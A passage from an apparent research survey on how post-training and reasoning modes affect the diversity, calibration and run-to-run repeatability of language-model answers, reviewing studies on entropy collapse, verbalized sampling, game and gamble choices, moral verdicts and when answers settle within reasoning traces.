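Liu blames DPO for the narrowing, because the share of questions with only one group rose most at that stage in Zephyr. But the number of groups fell about as much during supervised fine-tuning as during DPO. Tulu 3's final model, by contrast, was about as varied as its base model. Zephyr and Tulu 3 both used β = 0.1 in preference training, so the strength of the penalty does not explain the difference. Tulu 3 used more varied preference data, corrected for a bias towards long answers, and ended with reinforcement learning on checkable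 rewards.

OLMo 2 went through the same kinds of stages as Tulu 3, yet its sampling error grew at every stage. The two results are compatible because they come from measuring different things. A model can word an explanation in many ways and still give the same single-letter or single-number answer almost every time. For forced choices, the sampling errors are probably the better guide. Liu's work comes from a single independent author but has the advantage of using ordinary questions.

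### Falling entropy in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored above average for the same problem. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on about 17,000 maths problems. The entropy of the model's next-token distributions quickly fell to a low level, which researchers call entropy collapse, and its answers became less diverse. Entropy also fell on prompts unrelated to maths, though by less.

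Jin and colleagues trace the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens from above-average attempts. Training raises the probability of these tokens, and it does so more often for tokens the model already favours because they appear in more of its attempts. Tomihari suggests why the effect could spread to other prompts. In the two small models he examined, the internal representations of different texts pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 means the same direction). As a result, rewarding a token after one text also tends to raise its probability after others. This analysis covers only one component of each training update, so it does not predict how far entropy will fall.

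Training can improve reasoning without causing this collapse in entropy. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that applied only when entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy then stayed near that level, and accuracy on a set of competition problems rose more than it did without the bonus. Another remedy was to loosen the limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability, which lets rare but successful tokens gain more. Raising this limit from 0.20 to 0.28 prevented the collapse and increased entropy.

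The effect of temperature is less clear once training has narrowed a model's distribution. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, let models attempt problems up to 16 times and measured the share they solved at least once. This share should rise if a higher temperature makes a model try different approaches. It rose for Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the temperature went from 0.1 to 0.6, but fell for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had more reinforcement learning for reasoning. In the Thinking model, the most likely token typically had over 90% of the probability, and the top two together had over 99%.

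Temperature could still change the answers of such models despite these results. The highest temperature tested was 0.6, because higher settings could make the models loop endlessly, so the effect of a temperature of 1 remains unknown from this test. The measure also counts only correct answers, so sixteen different wrong answers score the same as sixteen identical wrong ones.

Tan and colleagues also read next-token predictions from the intermediate layers and found much higher entropy there than in the last layer. A decoder that mixes these earlier predictions into the final one raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by about one percentage point on average. They interpret the higher entropy as exploration that training suppressed only in the last layer. But it could also mean that the computation was unfinished at that point, and the small gain does not show which explanation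 is right.

### Calibration before and after post-training

For questions with correct answers, calibration provides an independent check on whether a model's distribution is too narrow. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Training on next-token prediction encourages calibration because it heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

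OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made it widely known that post-training can worsen calibration. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely, while the post-trained model's matched less well. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) had found that a model trained on human feedback looked poorly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to about 2.5 largely corrected this.

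A temperature of 2.5 shrinks a log-probability gap of 5 nats between two answers to 2 nats, which lowers confidence from 99.3% to 88%. If a single temperature matches confidence to average accuracy across many questions, post-training must have widened the gaps by roughly the same factor, as a typicality bias would. Jang and colleagues' temperature of 17 does not contradict this, because they were matching a requested split on one prompt rather than average accuracy over many questions.

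Later work on reinforcement learning suggests that the penalty for moving away from the reference model matters. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, trained a small Qwen2.5 base model on maths with and without this penalty. They sampled ten answers to each test question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then grouped the questions by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

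This calibration error was about 0.10 for the base model. It rose by 0.108 without the penalty and by 0.023 with it, but maths accuracy rose by 20 percentage points without the penalty and by only 10 with it. Li and colleagues propose capping the penalty for raising an answer's probability, and report that this keeps most of the accuracy gain and most of the improvement in calibration.

Li and colleagues measure confidence as a choice rate, so their results apply directly to repeated runs. When they removed the penalty and trained the model only to make failed attempts less likely, calibration error rose by 0.14, and the model gave even its correct answers with low confidence. A higher temperature would make this problem worse. Poor calibration after post-training can therefore mean that the answers vary too much.

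Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the probability of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the difference between them. Uniform sharpening would produce some of this, because probabilities approaching 100% have little room to differ. The result alone therefore does not rule out that raising the sampling temperature could reverse the change.

Liu notes that the amount of variation cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the TruthfulQA questions where all ten answers fell into one group. The entropy of individual tokens was still weakly informative, as it was higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

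### When the distribution is not too narrow

Not all post-trained models show collapse. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with human answers to three large social surveys and with human solutions to programming problems. They measured the agreement probability, which they call collision probability. For longer outputs such as programs, they used average similarity instead of exact agreement.

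On the surveys, three of the four models repeated their own answers more often than the human level, by factors of 1.6 to 2.9 at the median. On the programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model produced more varied programs than people did. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the models closer to the human level, whether they had varied too little or too much.

All four models in this study had already been post-trained when the experiment began, so the study does not compare them before and after. It does show that further training can reverse excessive agreement. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's agreement probability differs from the target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. At a divergence of 0.01, for example, the two can differ by at most 0.1. A model that has learned the human distribution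 well therefore cannot be much more repeatable than people.

A model's answers should vary as much as people's do only if the task is to imitate people. If someone asks ten times what happens to swallowed watermelon seeds, ten correct answers that they pass harmlessly through the body are better than nine correct answers and one that they grow in the stomach. A base model may produce the myth because people write it. Post-training that removes the myth makes the distribution of answers narrower and more accurate, so the extra confidence is warranted.

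Preference questions have no correct answers, so accuracy can't be used to compare models on them. If a base model splits 70/30 between two outcomes and its post-trained version picks one of them in 99% of runs, the post-trained model may have a settled preference of its own, or it may have learned that its developers reward one kind of answer. The base model's split may only reflect disagreement among the writers of its training text, so raising the post-trained model's temperature until it also splits 70/30 would not reveal a truer preference.

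### Asking for probabilities instead of choices

Post-trained models often sample poorly, so researchers have tried asking them to state the distribution. Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which prompts a model to list several answers with a probability for each. According to Liu's summary of their results, the method recovers about two thirds of the base model's diversity without retraining.

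Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average error on the five targets was 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities or a list of 20 example draws, but 0.52 when it drew one answer at a time. The targets were already in the prompt, so stating the probabilities required little more than copying them. GPT-4o also wrote the lists in nearly the same order each time, so the items were not independent draws. When it wrote a list of only one item, its error was at least 0.30 on every target they tried.

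Opinion surveys are a harder test because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 five-option questions from Pew Research Center polls. In one method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 people, described by age, income, party and three other attributes. In the other, it estimated the distribution of the public's answers in a single response. The error against the real poll was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the estimate.

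The simulated people's answers varied very little when a question was repeated. In a subset of 100 person-question pairs, 57 gave the same answer in all 50 runs. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the error of the pooled answers only from 0.479 to 0.463 on 13 of the questions. Varying the prompt instead, by changing the order of the options and the wording of the question, worked better and cut the error on the full set to 0.36.

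Not every model can describe a distribution accurately. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) studied the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. For most of the distribution families tested, the model could name the family and its parameters correctly, but the probabilities it wrote out were badly wrong, with a median error of 0.71. Verbalized sampling therefore helped little. Choosing the best temperature for each target, with knowledge of the right answer, removed only 19% of the sampling error.

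Arabi and colleagues trained the model to sample answers in the requested proportions. Ordinary rewards hinder this because they score one answer at a time, and no single answer to a request for a 70/30 split is wrong. Giving a whole group of answers one shared score also fails with the usual algorithm, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. This leaves zero for every answer, so there is no training signal.

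The solution rewards each answer with twice the difference between its target probability and its share of the other answers in the group. Suppose the targets are 30% for B and 70% for A, but only 10% of the other answers are B. The reward for B is then 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4, and the reward for A is 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4. Training makes B more common until the shares match the targets. On five families of distributions not seen in training, it removed 36% of the error not due to chance. Scores on a broad test of knowledge barely changed.

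A further experiment trained the model on coloured balls in urns and on answers to opinion questions from different countries. Sampling error fell from 0.25 at the best temperature to 0.04 or less on new prompts of the same kinds. It also fell by more than half on versions where the model had to infer the probabilities from the context. Performance on the knowledge test dropped by about two percentage points. The experiment used only one very small model, but it shows that post-training does not have to produce nearly identical draws.

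### What a stated distribution describes

If a model's output gives 70% for A and 30% for B, the percentages could be an estimate of what people would choose, a forecast of the model's own answers in repeated runs, or a statement of how strongly it favors A. Jang and colleagues explicitly asked about the population in their survey prompt, so the accuracy of the model's estimates is evidence of knowledge about people. They also found almost no correlation across questions between the error of the estimate and the error of the simulated people, so the model was not noticeably better at simulating people on questions where its estimates were more accurate.

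For a base model, the first two meanings are close, because its choice rates come from predicting what people write. Post-training can separate them, so the model's descriptions and choices may no longer agree. Llama's base model could list draws from a stated distribution with an error of at most 0.17. Its instruction-tuned version did this slightly better on most targets but was a worse sampler overall.

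A model's stated 70/30 split between two options therefore cannot replace a measured choice rate, and it should not be treated as the model's own uncertainty without a test. One test would be to ask the model how often it will choose option A in 100 separate runs of a particular prompt, and then do those runs. If it predicts 70 and chooses A 100 times, its prediction does not describe its behaviour. A correct prediction of 100 would show that the model can forecast its choices, but not whether they come from a strong preference or from a small one that training amplified.

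## Experiments that run the same choice with reasoning off and on

In theory, reasoning can make a model's repeated choices agree more or less often, and experiments have found both. Agreement rose sharply when the payoffs favoured neither option and when the prompt asked for a random pick. It fell in some tests on tasks with correct answers, but other such tests were inconclusive. For moral choices, there is too little published data to tell.

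Few studies send the same prompt to the same model many times with reasoning off and on. Most were designed to measure accuracy or the typical answer, so estimating repeatability from their figures takes extra arithmetic.

### When neither option is better

The clearest comparison comes from *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), which had three open-weight models play a game with reasoning off and on. It used the same weights and a temperature of 1 in both conditions, and sent every prompt 40 times. The models had to reply with a single letter when reasoning was off, and to think step by step and end with a sentence naming their choice when it was on.

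The game is a version of matching pennies. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row earns k times a base prize if the choices are Top and Left, twice the base prize if they are Bottom and Right, and the base prize otherwise. Column earns more in the two cases where Row earns the base prize. The prompts used neutral letters in place of the action names. Three pairs of letters, two ways of assigning them to the actions, and two listing orders made twelve prompts for each version of the game.

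At k = 2, the payoffs give Row no reason to favour either action. With reasoning off, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B usually chose the action listed first. Based on its choice rates in the twelve prompts with a base prize of $100, two runs of the same prompt would agree about 78% of the time. With reasoning on, it chose the first-listed action in 1,432 of 1,440 replies across three base prizes, so two runs would agree about 99% of the time.

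Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning changed even more. With reasoning off, it chose Top in 52.5% and 40% of runs on the two prompts where the letter J stood for Top, which is close to an even split. With reasoning on, it chose the first-listed action in 1,438 of 1,440 replies. In both models, reasoning raised agreement by making the choice almost always follow the listing order. Swapping the order would reverse nearly every answer, so the higher agreement does not show a preference for either action.

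At k = 8, Top offers a much larger prize. With reasoning off, two runs of Qwen3.8 would agree only about 61% of the time at the $100 base prize, although it chose Top more often than Bottom in ten of the twelve prompts. With reasoning on, every model in the experiment chose Top in at least 95% of replies, so two runs of the same model would agree at least 90% of the time. For Qwen3.8, reasoning mostly strengthened an existing majority for Top.

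With Google's Gemma 4 31B, reasoning reversed the answer in most prompts that listed Top second, but repeated runs agreed almost perfectly whether reasoning was off or on. With reasoning off, at k = 4 and a base prize of $100, the model always chose the first-listed action, which was Top in six prompts and Bottom in the other six. With reasoning on, it picked Top in all 40 replies for 65 of the 72 prompts with k at 4 or 8.

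The more repeatable choices were not better play, since in equilibrium Row chooses Top half the time whatever the value of k. Column's payoffs do not depend on k, and Column could exploit any other split. Foster read a random sample of replies at the two higher values of k. In every sampled reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities but then argued for one action.

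### Gambles

Risky choices should be a good test because an experimenter can make the two options as close in appeal as desired. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models either a 50% chance of winning 20 points or a sure amount between 5 and 15. They presented each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times at temperature 1 and estimated the amount at which the model was indifferent between the two options. They measured sampling stability as the standard deviation of that estimate, so a lower figure means more repeatable choices.

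The standard deviation was 0.002 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. (The paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but by its own definition Opus 5 is the least stable.) Mikaelson and colleagues argue that newer models are more stable because they are more likely to calculate expected values and choose the larger one. This would explain high agreement, since traces that apply this rule reach the same choice unless the sure amount is exactly 10.

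However, all four models ran with their providers' default reasoning, so the figures do not show what happens when reasoning is off. The experiment also compared a step-by-step prompt with a request for a direct answer in 15 OpenAI models, but it measured how far the indifference point moved, which is a change in the typical choice rather than in how much choices vary.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also compares how often models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family gamble across many lotteries with thinking on and off. That rate does not measure repeatability, because a model that always gambles on the same seven of ten lotteries and never on the other three scores the same 70% as one that gambles on each lottery in 70% of runs.

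### Requests for a random pick

Foster also gave the models a task with no opponent and no prizes. The prompt asked for one letter with a stated probability and the other letter the rest of the time. In each setting, each model answered twelve versions of the prompt at nine probabilities from 1% to 99%, with 40 repeats of each combination, for a total of 4,320 replies. Excluding the requests for an even split leaves 3,840 replies, and a perfect sampler would give the less likely letter in about 666 of them.

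With reasoning off, Nemotron gave it 1,450 times, far too often. With reasoning on, it did so 46 times. Qwen3.8 gave the less likely letter in some direct answers but never after reasoning, and its average error over the nine targets doubled from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. Gemma 4 never gave the less likely letter in either setting, so reasoning could not make its answers any more uniform. (People given similar tasks tend to match the stated probabilities.)

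Reasoning therefore raised agreement in a task where high agreement is a failure. Similarly, GPT-4o still sampled badly when Jang and colleagues told it to write out a sampling procedure.

Models also failed to choose randomly when shown their own earlier choices. Foster had them make ten decisions in a row with reasoning on. For a 50/50 request, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while independent draws would produce an even split in about 12. Five of the six models in this test, three of them commercial, switched letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time. The pooled shares were close to 50%, but each choice depended on the ones before it. Standard estimates of a choice rate assume independent runs, so they would not apply to these sequences.

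A random number from outside the model worked much better. When the three open-weight models could request a number between 0 and 1, they gave the less likely letter 663, 667 and 667 times out of 3,840, almost exactly the expected 666. Access to the tool was not enough in the game, where no prompt told the models which probabilities to use. Gemma 4 requested a number in 98% of decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at the two higher values of k, and as Row it kept choosing Top almost every time as the prize grew.

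### Questions with a correct answer

The evidence does not show that reasoning raises agreement most in tasks with a correct answer, even though different reasoning traces can converge on that answer.

*Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) asked two models the same closed-ended questions about medical images three times at temperature 0.8. Turning on the thinking mode lowered the consistency of the answers by 8.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.84% for ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL. Gemini's answers became less consistent in almost every question category. For Seed1.5-VL, neither mode was consistently ahead, and with only three rounds such a small difference may be chance.

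The Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, found a similar drawback in models without built-in reasoning. Asking them to think step by step usually raised average accuracy a little, but it also made answers more variable and sometimes caused errors on questions the models otherwise got right.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone by tapping through its screens and found that reasoning spread their actions over a wider range. Reasoning improved performance on steps where an agent had been unstable without it and worsened performance on steps where the agent had been stable. Agents did worse with reasoning when they had one attempt per task, but better when they had eight attempts and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

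An extreme example shows why such a reversal suggests greater variability. Suppose an agent without reasoning always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and never the other 40, while with reasoning it has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Reasoning then lowers the average number of tasks solved in one attempt from 60 to 50, but raises the number solved at least once in eight attempts from 60 to nearly 100.

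The phone experiment also included a condition that kept a reasoning trace fixed and sampled only the action after it, to separate randomness in the trace from randomness in the final answer. The trace's content strongly influenced the action, which suggests that much of the added variation comes from differences between traces.

The contrast between stable and unstable steps needs more caution, because some steps look stable in a handful of runs only by luck. New runs of those steps will tend to look less stable whether or not the agent reasons, and steps that went badly by chance will tend to improve. If the same runs both classified the steps and served as the baseline, this regression to the mean would produce part of the pattern. Comparing the reasoning runs with a new set of runs without reasoning would avoid the problem.

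### Accuracy and reliability on trick questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests models on 100 questions that most adults find easy, such as whether to walk or drive a rental car to an agency across the street. It reports accuracy and "consistency", the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every run. The text gives ten runs per question, but the leaderboard counts 300 answers per model, or three per question.

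This kind of consistency can rise simply because a model knows more answers, and a model that is wrong every time scores zero. A better measure of repeatability is the number of questions a model got right in some runs and wrong in others. GPT-5.4 gave 212 correct answers with thinking off. The 63 questions it always answered correctly account for 189 of them, which leaves 23. Each question with mixed results contributes one or two correct answers out of three, so there were between 12 and 23 such questions. The same calculation gives the last column of this table.

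| Model and setting | Accuracy | Correct in every run | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, off | 70.7% | 63% | 12 to 23 |
| GPT-5.4, on | 74.0% | 64% | 15 to 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, off | 77.3% | 71% | 10 to 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, on | 80.3% | 74% | 10 to 19 |

Thinking raised accuracy by about three percentage points in both models, but these totals do not show whether it changed repeatability. The range for Opus 4.6 is the same in both settings, while the range for GPT-5.4 is higher with thinking on but overlaps the range with thinking off. The per-question results would give exact counts.

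Tang also describes an "overthinking paradox", in which thinking helps with some types of question and hurts with others. With thinking on, GPT-5.4's accuracy on everyday physics questions fell by 26.7 percentage points. But each type has only five questions, so with three runs the drop is four answers out of 15. Sampling noise could produce several swings of that size among 20 types, though Tang's interpretation may still be right.

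### An economics exam with a misleading passage

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem came with and without an irrelevant passage, and with and without a request for a complete explanation. The models answered every version five times at temperature 0. Akimitsu's consistency score starts at 1 and drops by 0.2 each time the final answer changes across the five runs.

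The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, with similar drops for models that reason by default and models with no reasoning mode. However, it lowered the consistency score by 0.015 for the 17 models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 for the five with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that a model without reasoning repeats one wrong answer, while a reasoning model's answers vary.

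The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. A drop of 0.015 means about one extra changed answer per 13 sets of five runs. The score also combines right and wrong answers, so the claim about repeated wrong answers is inferred from accuracy falling while consistency rises. The two groups also contain different models, and the five without a reasoning mode were much less accurate on the original problems (44% against 67%), so the difference may reflect age, size or training as much as reasoning.

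The request for an explanation provides a better comparison, because every model answered every problem both with and without it. The request raised the share of responses containing an explanation from 58% to 93% and the share of correct answers by about six percentage points. Its effect on the consistency score was 0.009, with a standard error of 0.007, so there was no clear change in how often answers matched.

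That result applies to temperature 0, where the variation does not come from ordinary sampling. Many of the models also reasoned before both kinds of answer, and some gave explanations unprompted. All of this would make the effect of the request smaller than that of turning reasoning fully off or on.

### Moral verdicts

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer for different reasoning traces to converge on. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five models with reasoning off and on, using the same weights for each model. The 100 scenarios included trolley problems, cases about loyalty and purity, and policy questions such as autonomous weapons. Some came in pairs with different wording or in sets of three that varied a person's background.

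Each model answered every scenario three times in each setting. It gave a verdict (permissible or not), then its confidence, an ethical label such as "utilitarian", and a short justification. Because the justification came after the verdict, it could not influence the verdict when reasoning was off. Of 3,000 calls, 2,963 returned a usable answer. Madur took the majority verdict from each set of three runs and counted how often it changed between settings.

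| Model | Temperature | Mean reasoning tokens | Majority verdict changed | Ethical label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Default | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Default | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Within a setting, the three verdicts differed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The paper's only figure for run-to-run variability is this one range for all ten combinations of model and setting, so it does not show whether reasoning made verdicts more or less repeatable. Madur has released the individual responses, so anyone could count the scenarios in each setting where the verdicts differed.

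Even that count would be rough. A model that gives the same verdict in 90% of runs will give three identical verdicts 73% of the time, so three runs miss most scenarios with moderate variability. The models run at temperature 0 would probably have varied more at temperature 1. Comparing models is harder still, because their temperatures differ and the longest average reasoning was 80 times the shortest. Gemini's "off" condition also allows a little reasoning, because that is its lowest setting.

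The range does help to judge the changes in majority verdicts. If a model calls an act permissible with probability p on each run, three runs split with probability 3p(1 − p). When p is 0.5, three runs split 75% of the time, and the majorities of two independent sets of three runs differ 50% of the time, which is two thirds as often. This ratio is lower at any other value of p, so chance alone should change the majority verdict in at most two thirds as many scenarios as those where three runs split.

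With seven split scenarios, the most in any setting, chance would produce fewer than five changed majorities. Chance could easily explain the one change each in Claude and Gemini. It is less likely to explain all eight in DeepSeek or all nine in Qwen3.5, so reasoning probably changed some verdicts in those two models. The numbers are small, however, and the 95% interval for Qwen3.5 runs from 4% to 15%. A changed verdict at temperature 0 may also reflect only a small shift in a nearly even choice.

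Madur's main finding concerns agreement between models, which was almost identical with reasoning off and on over all scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 with it off and 0.79 with it on (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On the 21 scenarios where at least one model had dissented with reasoning off, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten with reasoning on. On the 79 where all five models had agreed with reasoning off, a model dissented in four with reasoning on.

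Regression to the mean could produce both shifts, because Madur sorted the scenarios by their results with reasoning off. Scenarios chosen for disagreement can easily move towards agreement, while those chosen for perfect agreement can only move away from it. Madur reports the narrowing on disputed cases as tentative, since it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

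Reasoning also made some models treat similar cases more alike. Without it, DeepSeek excused a poor parent for stealing food but condemned a middle-class professional who simply did not pay. Its verdicts differed within three of the ten sets that varied a person's background, but within only one set when it used reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two sets to one. A difference in verdict may be justified when one person is hungry and the other is not. These counts measure consistency across prompts and do not show whether a model would repeat its verdict on the same prompt.

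### Longer answers and similarity of text

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) examined whether short and long answers reveal the same values. The study tested base and post-trained versions of five families of small open-weight models. For short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and its choices gave a score for each of 301 values, such as honesty or privacy. For long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance, and a value scored higher if it appeared earlier.

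The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, so answer length can change which values appear to matter most to a model. Post-training modestly improved the match. Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, since choosing an action and ordering a list are different tasks. The long answers were also the final output rather than reasoning before a choice, so the weak correlation does not show how reasoning affects repeated choices.

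Nair and Wang did repeat the long answers. They sampled ten at temperature 0.9 and compared the order of values in each pair. Post-trained models were more consistent than their base models, which fits with how post-training often makes outputs less varied elsewhere. The order was more stable for everyday dilemmas than for public issues such as crime and technology.

Another way to compare long answers is to measure the similarity of their text. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each. A separate program turned every answer into a list of numbers (a vector) representing its meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between answers to the same question was 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini.

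They then rewrote each question in five ways that asked for a particular style of reasoning, such as thinking step by step or comparing possible explanations. Similarity between responses to the five versions was 0.962 for GPT-5 and 0.966 for Gemini. GPT-5 therefore appears more consistent when the wording changes than when it stays the same, and they report this difference as statistically significant.

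The two scores differ because the first compares single answers, while the second compares averages of 30 answers, and averaging removes most of the random variation. If GPT-5's single answers to an identical question have a similarity of 0.932, two averages of 30 such answers should have a similarity of about 0.997. The observed 0.962 is lower, so changing the reasoning style changed the content of the answers.

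Neither score measures a choice. Two answers about whether bird flu can pass through breast milk could get a high similarity score because they share most of their text, yet reach opposite conclusions. The study also varied the wording of the question and never compared reasoning off with reasoning on. To test whether reasoning made the conclusions more repeatable, a researcher would have to extract a yes or no from each answer and compare them across runs with reasoning off and on.

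## Evidence from within the reasoning text

Comparing runs with reasoning off and on can show whether reasoning makes choices more repeatable, but not where in the text two runs diverge. To find where, researchers interrupt a reasoning trace at successive points and measure which answers the model might still give. They have mostly done this with maths problems and factual questions, where many answers stop changing well before the trace ends.

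### Two ways to interrupt a trace

A researcher can force an early answer by cutting the reasoning trace after, say, its tenth sentence, adding words such as "The answer is", and reading the probabilities of the possible answers. In resampling, which is slower, the researcher keeps the first ten sentences, lets the model finish the reasoning many times, and counts how often it reaches each answer.

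Forcing an immediate answer and resampling the rest of the reasoning can give different results. Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24 and has written "17 × 20 = 340". If it has to answer immediately, its probability may be spread over several answers, but nearly every continuation of the reasoning will reach 408. Only resampling estimates how likely each final answer is, given the text so far. Before the model has written any reasoning, a forced answer is the same as a direct answer, and resampling gives the choice rates with reasoning on.

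### When the answer settles

Forced answers suggest that models often lean towards an answer before they start reasoning. *Think or Not?* (2025) tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on several benchmarks. When the model went on to answer correctly, its forced answer at the start already had lower entropy and gave the correct option a higher probability. The effect was strongest on two knowledge benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems with two possible answers, entropy rose before it fell.

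This comparison does not show that the initial lean determines the final answer, because it is between different questions, and easy questions probably have both lower entropy at the start and more correct answers. A stopping rule gives better evidence that answers settle early. When *Think or Not?* ended the reasoning as soon as entropy was low enough, QwQ-32B used 50.8% fewer tokens across six benchmarks, and its average accuracy rose slightly.

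In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every reasoning step on 100 problems in maths, science, coding and logic. They describe an abrupt shift from exploration, where entropy is high, to convergence, where it is low. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, accuracy was below 20% before the shift and above 60% after it. The table shows how far into the trace the shift came.

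| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33.9% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.0% | 52.0% |

The change may be less abrupt than the averaged curves suggest. Before averaging, Xu and colleagues aligned the traces at the point where each one's entropy fell most steeply. Averaging gradual but noisy curves this way would also produce a sudden drop. The paper includes some individual traces as further evidence. And because the answers were forced, a sudden drop may only mark when the model finished a calculation, as in the multiplication example.

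Resampling showed a more gradual effect in a different task. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions where the hint made the model choose the hinted answer more often, by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they took one reasoning trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted its first sentence, its first two sentences and so on into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times from each point.

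The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues had selected traces that ended in that answer, so some rise was inevitable, but the selection does not explain why the rise was gradual.

The last part of a reasoning trace often has little effect on the answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on 500 maths problems into segments at turning points with high token entropy. Dropping everything after the last turning point removed 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. The model must therefore have given the same correct answer to at least 85% of the problems with and without the last segment. Dropping the last four segments removed 67.4% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by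 8.6 percentage points.

A shortened trace may already contain the answer, so the model only has to copy it. Papamichalis and Ruane tested this by giving a small DeepSeek model its own traces for grade-school maths problems and asking for the answer. Accuracy was 75.5% when they removed only the boxed final answer from the traces, and fell to 41.2% when they also deleted the final sentence and every restatement of the correct answer. The extra deletions also removed some reasoning, so copying may explain only part of the drop.

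### Switches that the final answer hides

For much of a reasoning trace, the most likely final answer may differ from the one the trace ends with. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models for such switches on three maths benchmarks and one science benchmark. Each model wrote one trace per question. After every 16 tokens of a trace, the researchers had the model finish it 16 times at temperature 0.7 and recorded the distribution of final answers. In one example, the most common answer changed from 12 to 18 partway through the trace.

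Entropy does not reveal these switches either, because a 90/10 split between two answers has the same entropy as a 10/90 split. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared traces from different models on the same question and found that traces with similar entropy curves could have different leading answers.

They also classified traces by what happened to the correct answer. In a "rescue", a wrong answer leads at first but the correct one leads at the end. In an "escape", the correct answer loses its lead. In a "stochastic miss", the correct answer leads at the end of the trace but the run still gives a wrong answer. Models with similar accuracy could have very different mixtures of these types, so equally accurate models can reach their answers in different ways.

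Sixteen continuations are too few to identify the more likely answer when the split is close. If the true split is 55/45, a sample of 16 puts the less likely answer ahead 26% of the time and produces a tie another 18% of the time. Some of the recorded switches must therefore be sampling noise.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues count a trace as committed once one answer holds at least 80% of the continuations for the rest of the trace. Instruction tuning made traces commit earlier and switch less often, which is consistent with outputs narrowing after post-training. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 in four models delayed commitment on average and spread the continuations over more answers, but had a smaller effect on switching. These averages exclude traces that never commit, so they may understate the effect of temperature.

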